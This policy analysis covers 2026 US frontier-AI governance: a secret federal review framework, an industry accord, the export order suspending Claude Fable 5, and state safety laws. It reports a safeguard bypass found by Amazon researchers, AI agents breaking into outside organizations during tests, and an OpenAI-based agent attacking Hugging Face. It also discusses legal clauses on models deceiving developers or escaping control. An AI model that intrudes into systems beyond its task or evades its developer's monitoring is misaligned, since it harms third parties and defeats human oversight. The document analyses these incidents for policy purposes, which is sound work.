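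A secret threshold works especially badly when submission is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic can assume that their best models are of interest, but a smaller developer may not know whether its model is close to the threshold. That uncertainty also gives a developer that would rather avoid a review an honest excuse for not asking. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* therefore suggests keeping the hacking benchmarks classified while publishing a measure of compute or capability that tells developers whether the government will review their models.

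Heim and Koessler recommended much the same role for compute. The government could, for instance, publish a threshold of 10^26 operations at which developers should contact it, then use the NSA's test to settle the remaining questions. The threshold would still miss small, efficient models, so officials would need a way to call in other models. But more developers would know whether they were expected to contact the government.

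### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed this on 3 August but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

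Companies learned more at a White House meeting the next day. Semafor reported in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* that the leading developers had not seen the details beforehand, and it expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies given access to the framework. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the text.

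The public knows the framework's scope only from leaks and brief descriptions. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites Politico's sources as saying that the framework would cover only American developers' top products and exempt cheaper ones. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes it as applying to models whose code is not public. If both accounts are right, the framework does not cover Chinese open-weight models.

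As of 10 September, according to CBS News, the White House had still not published the framework or said when it might. Neither the government nor the companies had to disclose the results of a review, or even whether a company had taken part. The public knows about one important case because Altman chose to say that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra. He called the process "productive".

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, had requested the documents on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued on 1 September after the agencies did not produce them. In the lawsuit, the group asks for the framework's text, the list of participants, the terms they accepted and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, but not the classified benchmarks or the threshold. It also wants to know which law the government is relying on, since officials have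 not named one.

The two sides reached an agreement in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents. On 13 October the text was still unavailable, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed unanswered questions, including whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to Britain, whose institute needs the same models. The administration does not appear to have published the framework by early December.

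### Objections and the case for secrecy

In July, before the framework was finished, the Congressional Research Service said that voluntary review could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short. It also noted that the order provided no new money and did not make clear which organizations would do the technical work. Like the reports that Commerce once planned to collect, a government store of sensitive model details could attract spies.

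Developers that take part may face probing questions about a model's design, training data and red-teaming results. The service raised this as a possible drawback of participation, but it could also be one of the main benefits to the government, which would otherwise know only what a developer volunteers.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) is more concerned about the NSA's position, because the agency's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and nobody outside can catch mistakes. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models independently. These centres already have secure facilities and qualified staff, and they do not depend on money from AI companies. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

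The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. This would be the easier reform, because a list of qualifications would contain no information about how to hack a power station. It also matters commercially, because a bank or software company that gets a powerful model weeks before its competitors has an advantage, and nobody can currently check why the government approved that company and not another. Independent assessors would add some time and expense to a review that lasts at most 30 days, and they would not help with a developer that never submits its model.

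The administration has said little in its defence. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, the official who confirmed that the framework was complete acknowledged that it was not classified, but said this "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reports that the White House has also argued that parts of the evaluation legitimately need to be confidential. The hacking tests do, but that does not explain why the public cannot see an unclassified procedure.

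A Semafor columnist offered a fuller defence than the officials did. He argued that the science of AI safety was too immature to certify any model as safe, so the government had no reliable standard to hide. In his view, the real use of early access was to give the government a head start in cyber defence and attack, which it would want to keep private. This plausibly explains why the NSA has such a large role. But if he is right, the public should not treat a completed review as evidence that a model is safe.

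Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* assumes almost the opposite purpose. It argues that governments evaluate models to build public trust, and that an evaluation nobody can examine cannot do so. Executive Order 14409 is mostly about security and protecting infrastructure, which fits the columnist's reading better. A secret review could help agencies repair their networks in time even if it didn't build public trust.

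### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which also appears in news reports as SpaceXAI or SpaceX. The accord followed a summer in which AI agents broke into outside organizations during tests. It puts most of the responsibility for preventing such break-ins on the companies.

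Each company promised four layers of control, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains:

- It will monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry, and make sure that they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team will check that this monitoring works and fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment.
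- An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and see that the company acts on them.

The accord covers biological and chemical threats, which the June order left out, and it applies during training as well as before release. It does not use a compute threshold or a classified one, appoint a common auditor, or choose a testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, so for now each can hire its own auditor and decide with that auditor what to examine.

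The board committee and the auditor are real additions compared with the White House commitments of July 2023. They only partly solve the trouble Wang and colleagues had checking those commitments, because an auditor reports to the company's board and not to the public. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. Meta and Nvidia signed, although neither was among the five companies with announced CAISI agreements.

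Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the version of the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Members of Congress had already introduced bills that would make some testing compulsory.

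The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a turn away from the June order's government scrutiny and towards corporate self-policing. However, the two can operate together. A company could give the NSA a model for 30 days under the order so the agency can test its capabilities, and have a private auditor check the company's internal controls under the accord, mainly to see whether it can control the model.

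On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which he had told the government to call "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. According to Crowell & Moring, the Force is to produce a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, so it would be due around 1 February 2027.

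The accord had no timetable until the Force met the signatories on 3 December. According to a White House statement that day, reported by Reuters in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for introducing internal controls, including controls to stop models from entering digital systems "in unexpected ways". They also committed to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

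Four weeks is a short time to choose an auditor for a frontier AI company, unless the company already works with one. The auditors are also due a month before the minimum standards they would presumably check compliance with. They could usefully help write those standards, but they would then be judging companies against rules they had helped design. The statement sets no date for publishing an audit.

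## The June 2026 export-control order on Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed an order making government review voluntary, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to stop offering two models it had released that week. The department acted by private letter under export-control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this the first use of that law to control access to an AI model.

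### From release to withdrawal

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping with hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had thought that no existing safeguards were good enough to release such a model publicly.

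The government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required a licence before any foreign national could use either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026). Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply.

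The requirement also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said the company was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to its other partners at home and abroad.

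### What the government had already tested

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, the UK's AISI, private organizations and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours red-teaming the model's safeguards in the weeks before release. It said none of them had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of dangerous tasks.

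Anthropic did not say which American agency took part, how many of the hours were the government's, or what officials concluded. Its account does show that the voluntary system worked as designed up to the release. Anthropic had given two governments early access, but a weakness still turned up.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the weakness was. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, said the weakness could make a cyber weapon usable. According to Rozenshtein's summary of Sacks's account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. A senior official quoted in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) blamed the company's reaction for the order.

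Anthropic answered that the Amazon report involved only routine defensive work. It said less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same results. If so, suspending Fable 5 could not have kept this ability from a foreign military.

CAISI later tested both the original safeguards and an improved version, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That assessment is secondhand, and strong safeguards can still have a serious gap. But the assessment covers the safeguards in place when Commerce sent the letter, which makes it harder to understand why the situation was an emergency.

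### The letter and the law behind it

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security tell a single company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The bureau does not have to publish a rule or ask for public comment first. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

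The letter did give a legal ground. Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But he did not explain how those users would use the models, and Gizmodo notes that he did not mention cybersecurity. The regulation he cited covers a defined set of countries, but his order imposed a licence requirement for all foreign nationals, including Canadians.

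A more basic question is whether using a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the regulations treat a "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer a copy of the model's weights would probably qualify. But an ordinary user receives only answers to prompts, not the weights or source code. The bureau had long classified cloud computing as a service outside these regulations, and had said that potential access to a technology is not a release.

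Commerce could reply that access gives away some of the technology. A rival can collect a model's answers in bulk and use them to train its own model, a practice called distillation, and Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this. The essay responds with an analogy to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code with great effort, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from this kind of export.

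Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop, say, a restricted hacking tool. That would support controls on dangerous answers. To justify blocking all foreign use, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, which was the point in dispute. The letter also named the two models rather than a category of answers.

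Some lawyers were more sympathetic to the government. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the case that export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and that cautious officials would stop the exports first and settle the technical merits later. This is a reasonable defence of acting quickly, but it does less to show that answering a prompt is an export.

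No court decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge to cancel it (The Next Web, 2026). The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

In November 2026 Commerce claimed similar power over remote access to chips. Its new rule requires licences for advanced chips going to large data centres that serve companies based in China and certain other countries, even if the data centres are elsewhere. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) contrasts the rule with the bureau's earlier advice that the regulations did not cover selling computing capacity. Commerce had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it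 thought it needed legislation to do so.

The rule still doesn't settle the argument about Fable 5. It attaches duties to exported chips, whereas Anthropic's weights stayed on its servers. Commerce also published the rule and invited comments for 60 days, which it did not do for the June order.

### What Anthropic agreed to in return

Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The company had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but Fable 5 would also refuse more harmless programming requests as a result.

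Anthropic described its side in more detail. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it promised:

- earlier access for government testers to both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic engineers working alongside them;
- prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and a chance for officials to test the fixes;
- staff and computing power for joint research;
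- work on a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

Anthropic said this list combined existing work with new proposals, so not all of it was a concession to get the models back. The company also did not promise to wait for approval. But it had just lost its two best models for eighteen days and would find it hard to ignore an objection from officials who had tested the next one.

Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) quotes the end of Lutnick's letter, in which Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The firm found no criteria for reimposing it and no provision for notice, a hearing or an appeal. Spencer Fane had represented Legion and so was hardly neutral, but the quoted wording supports its main point, because "should circumstances change" could cover almost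 anything.

Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, began drafting their own criteria for judging jailbreaks. They proposed scoring how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the first score would be close to zero. Officials might have scored it differently, but both sides would have been using the same criteria.

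### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI began a limited release of GPT-5.6 on the same day the government eased the restrictions on Mythos 5. Sam Altman told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report by The Information cited in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). That went further than Executive Order 14409, under which the government and the developer choose trusted partners together.

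Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he did not like "the government picking the customers", CNA reported. Testing can identify faults for the developer to fix, but approving only certain customers also favours those firms over their competitors.

### Leverage or licensing?

On a sympathetic reading, the government kept a coercive power in reserve, which gave companies a reason to take the voluntary system seriously. OpenAI accepted an unwelcome request two weeks after the order against Anthropic. In *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Ghaffary and Eastland link the two events and describe OpenAI as acting under pressure. Anthropic offered officials more access than before. The government also seemed to want a quick settlement. Sacks wrote, in a statement quoted by InfoQ (2026), that the government hoped Anthropic would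 fix the problem and return Fable 5 to general release as soon as possible.

Anthropic had already cooperated with testing, which counts against this reading and suggests that early access does not protect a company from an order. If Sacks's account is right, the order punished Anthropic for refusing a request after release, and other developers would learn to comply when officials call. That would give officials leverage, but the voluntary framework gives no guidance on what they may ask for in such a call.

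Politics makes the incentive even less clear. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon for designating it a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. This doesn't prove that officials acted out of spite, but it gives other companies a reason to think that good relations with the administration matter as much as good safeguards.

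The less sympathetic reading is that the United States had licensing in practice, without published criteria or a right of appeal. For eighteen days, Lutnick's letter did require Anthropic to apply for a licence, at least for foreign users. When he lifted the requirement, he wrote that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

Nobody outside the government knew what a company had to do to get that approval. On 18 June 2026, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick what evidence he had relied on, whether other public models had the same ability, what criteria he would use to lift the requirement, and who would decide. A licensing statute would normally settle these questions in advance.

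The order's limited scope counts against this reading. It applied to two models from one company and came after their release, so it did not establish a general licensing system. But it showed that officials could impose a licence requirement on a particular company within hours, and the evidence about procedure favours the second reading on balance.

Later events point in the same direction, though less clearly. In July two people told CNBC that the administration was deciding which organizations could use the newest frontier models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of the story, reports that a White House official replied that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. The denial is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's use of the word "approve", unless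 the official distinguished between approving a release and approving its first customers. The later review of GPT-6 Astra also followed unpublished rules.

Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block dangerous models, but under a law with clear rules. In an October letter to California's governor, reported in CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*, it proposed requiring officials to ask a court to block a model. A judge would then examine the evidence before the model became unavailable, which no judge did in June.

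On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model by at least six weeks to improve security. It said the delay was voluntary and that no incident had prompted it, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Fear of another order may have contributed, but the company also had commercial and safety reasons to avoid a flawed release, so the delay is weak evidence for the value of government leverage.

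## California, New York and Illinois: compute combined with revenue

California's law on frontier AI has been in force since January 2026, and the state's governor received Anthropic's letter that October. The law keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations from President Biden's revoked order and adds a second criterion, the developer's annual revenue. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. All three laws came after a stricter Californian bill failed in 2024.

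### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024, about three months after Biden signed his order. The bill covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing at market prices.

The cost condition would have made little difference at first. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so few models would have met only one of the two conditions. But if prices halved, $100 million would buy about 2.9 × 10^26 operations, and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would fall outside the bill. The dollar figure would therefore have raised the effective compute threshold as chips improved, without new legislation. This partly addresses the objection that a fixed compute threshold eventually covers much of the industry.

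Under the bill, a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 operations also counted as a new covered model, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. A model fine-tuned with less compute was only a "derivative" of the original. For an original model just above 10^26 operations, this threshold is close to the one-third rule that the European Commission adopted a year later. But the Californian figure was fixed, so it would have been a much smaller share of a very large model's compute.

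Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to submit its safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held it liable if a model under its direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The developer would also have needed a way to turn the model off. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that the bill would also have required testing and outside risk assessment, and that a first violation could have cost $10 million or more. The bill would also have placed duties on companies that supplied the computing power and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee development, but it would not have required state approval before a release.

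### Newsom's veto and the replies to it

The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe and was willing to have the state act without Congress. But in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom 2024), he objected to choosing models by size and cost. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized ones might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, regardless of whether the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

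The danger from small models is a reason to cover more models, while the harmlessness of basic functions is a reason to cover fewer. Of these two objections, the one about use is weaker for the risks that SB 1047 addressed, because a model that can help someone make a weapon can do so even if most customers use it to summarize emails. The EU had already met this difficulty when it tried to regulate general-purpose models by their uses.

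Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight. He said that leading AI researchers had helped shape the bill, rejected the suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis, and argued that nobody could enforce the companies' voluntary commitments.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a newsletter article published the following month, answered the point about size more fully. Without a threshold, a regulator who wants to judge models by their actual risk has to test every new one, which many start-ups could not afford, though large companies could. Most of the tests would also be wasted on models that nobody expected to be dangerous. The article therefore proposed using compute to decide which models to test, and imposing restrictions only if the tests found risks. Other possible filters, such as the number of users, are available only after release, when it may be too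 late.

This is a good defence of compute as a filter, but SB 1047 used its threshold to require more than testing. Every covered developer needed a shutdown mechanism and a safety plan, whatever its tests showed. Newsom's objection therefore had some merit under Heim and Koessler's principle that a crude measure justifies only light duties.

Some versions of SB 1047 also covered models as capable as those above the threshold, which would have dealt with part of the small-model problem. Transformer called this approach "a bit of a fudge" but said it might be necessary. However, a developer may have to build and test a model to learn whether the law applies.

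### The California report

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of researchers, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to recommend principles for a new law. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach, under which companies design their own safety practices but have to disclose enough for others to check them. It did not endorse a particular bill.

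The report compared four kinds of threshold measure: properties of the developer, such as its number of employees; the resources used to make the model, including training compute; the model's measured abilities; and its effects after release, such as how many people use it. The report raised concerns about rules based only on the developer's general size, because a small company can train a powerful model and a large retailer may train none.

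The working group considered compute the most attractive cost measure because a developer can estimate it early and others can check it to some extent. But compute corresponds only loosely to risk, so for most purposes the group preferred to combine it with another measure. Dangerous abilities and real effects are closer to what a regulator cares about, but they are harder to measure, and the evidence usually arrives late. The group also wanted the state to be able to revise its thresholds and, if necessary, replace the measure itself. National Law Review lists these "adaptive regulatory thresholds" among the report's main recommendations, alongside greater transparency and the reporting of harmful events.

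### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It took effect on 1 January 2026 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The law drops SB 1047's cost condition.

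The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. This settles whether a company must add its separate training stages together, which the 2024 federal proposal had left open. Unlike the EU's guidelines, the definition does not mention the computation used to generate synthetic data.

A "frontier developer" is a person or company that has trained, or started to train, such a model and has used or intends to use that much computing power. A business that uses a modest amount of computing power to adapt someone else's frontier model therefore seems to fall outside the definition. The law applies to a developer as soon as training starts, but it does not require the developer to tell the state that it has crossed the threshold. In the EU, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks.

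Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, with basic facts such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish certain employees for raising concerns. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it leaves out many people who might notice a problem.

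Most of the other duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, reduces the risk, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and handles risks from its internal use of models. When it releases a model, it must summarize its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

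Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

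A start-up with wealthy investors and no product is a frontier developer if it trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, but the revenue criterion exempts it from needing a safety framework or quarterly reports. It needs a transparency report only when it makes the model available to others. Its model could still be as capable as one from a company with billions in sales. Revenue is a sensible measure of which developers can afford compliance staff, but a poor indicator of which models are dangerous.

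The penalties add to this difference because the clause on civil penalties covers only large frontier developers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from them, but a smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law without facing that fine. Even for a large company the sum is modest. At $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's sales, while the maximum EU fine for the same company would be €15 million.

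SB 53 also requires the California Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider comparable federal and international thresholds, and whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it. It must also consider how simple the definitions are and whether outsiders can verify them. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) presented this review as the law's way of responding to new technology. But the department can only make recommendations, and the legislature would have to pass a new law to change the threshold. The European Commission can change its own threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

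The law still selects models by compute, so it largely fails to address Newsom's original objection. The legislature conceded in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The law differs from SB 1047 mainly in the duties it imposes. The public is less likely to mistake a law for full protection if it mostly requires large companies to publish documents, so missing a dangerous small model matters less.

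### Why disclosure and not state testing

The legislature relied on disclosure because, it said, major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but some of their reporting was too inconsistent or incomplete to protect the public. SB 53 made publishing these frameworks a legal duty, so companies had little reason to call the requirement unworkable. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

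Disclosure is also meant to produce evidence for later, more specific rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Disclosure also suited a governor who had vetoed a bill for lacking an empirical basis. State testing would have required evaluators and access to unreleased models, which Britain needed national funding and a good deal of diplomacy to obtain.

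The July 2025 draft of the bill required outside audits of whether large developers followed their own safety protocols, according to an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The audits would have begun only in 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require these audits. A company's framework must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but the law sets no minimum amount of outside assessment.

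This design is weak because the company writes the rules it has to follow. It can be fined for breaking its own framework, so a vague promise is legally safer than a precise one. SaferAI had already found in 2025 that almost no company's framework specified the model abilities at which it would pause development. SB 53 makes a framework binding but does not require it to say when the company would pause.

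Supporters think this is a reasonable trade-off for flexibility. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that transparency is too slow in an emergency. If officials learned from a company's report that a catastrophe was about to happen, SB 53 would give them no power to stop it. The group wanted any federal law to include that power. The federal government improvised such a power from export controls in June 2026, and the Fable 5 case exposed the problems with that approach.

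### The first year

The first serious test of California's SB 53 came in July 2026, when an agent running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state concluded that the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

The text helps to explain this result. A "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

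- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The Hugging Face attack was a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but no injuries were reported and it did not cause $1 billion in damage. The deception clause comes closest to covering it. That clause excludes evaluations designed to produce deception, which might not have ruled out the hacking test the OpenAI agent was taking. But the state would also have needed to find that the agent deceived OpenAI itself and that its behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk.

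If a foreign government stole the weights of the best American model and nobody was hurt, the first clause would not require the developer to report the theft. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must report such a theft within five days.

In Europe, lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers models still in testing. California's law clearly covers some risks from a developer's internal use of its models, and requires the developer to address them in incident reports and quarterly summaries. The law did not cover the Hugging Face attack because the harm fell below the high level the legislature had set.

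Pho reports that Wiener thinks the state should have gone with the original draft. SB 1047 would have required reports of incidents that increased the risk of serious harm, even if the harm had not yet happened. These included cases in which a model acted on its own without a user's request. Under that definition, OpenAI would probably have had to report.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack closely fits that description. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Because OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, its request is better evidence of a gap in the law than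 a complaint from a longtime supporter of regulation would be. But having just caused an incident, OpenAI also has an interest in seeing its competitors bound by the same rule.

SB 53 exempts developers' incident reports from California's public-records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymized summary of them until 1 January 2027. The quarterly summaries on internal use are also confidential. Outsiders therefore can't judge what the state has learned, just as they couldn't after the federal survey of January 2024.

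Singer and colleagues treat several basic questions as open: which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how the state should sort the incident information it receives. They argue that California's early answers will shape how it manages these risks for years. They want California to improve its capacity to evaluate models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and have the law address recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human researchers.

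They nevertheless call SB 53 "a critical first step". One of the report's writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, another works at Anthropic, and an adviser works at OpenAI. Their practical knowledge is valuable, but such a group can be expected to favour the basic design. Their request for fuller incident reporting carries more weight because it is a criticism.

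### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. She agreed to it on condition of amendments that brought it closer to California's law (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). Illinois followed with SB 315 in mid-2026. The three laws have nearly identical definitions and enforcement mechanisms, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

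| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Enacted mid-2026, audits from 2028 |
| Trigger | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Nearly the same | Nearly the same |
| Main duty | Publish and follow a safety framework | The same | The same, plus an annual independent audit |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Within 72 hours | Required |
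| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Similar enforcement |

New York mainly adds a shorter reporting deadline and a permanent oversight office. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it took place, compared with 15 days from discovery in California. The office, within the state's Department of Financial Services, which already regulates banks and insurers, will oversee the law and can make rules under it. The attorney general can sue for penalties, but private citizens have no right to sue under the law, as in California.

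Illinois made the largest addition by requiring large frontier developers to undergo an independent third-party audit every year from 2028. The law firm Akerman notes that the auditor checks whether the company follows its own stated protocols. Illinois does not decide which models are too dangerous to release. Akerman compares this approach to American securities law, which requires companies to tell investors the truth but leaves investors to judge which shares are worth buying.

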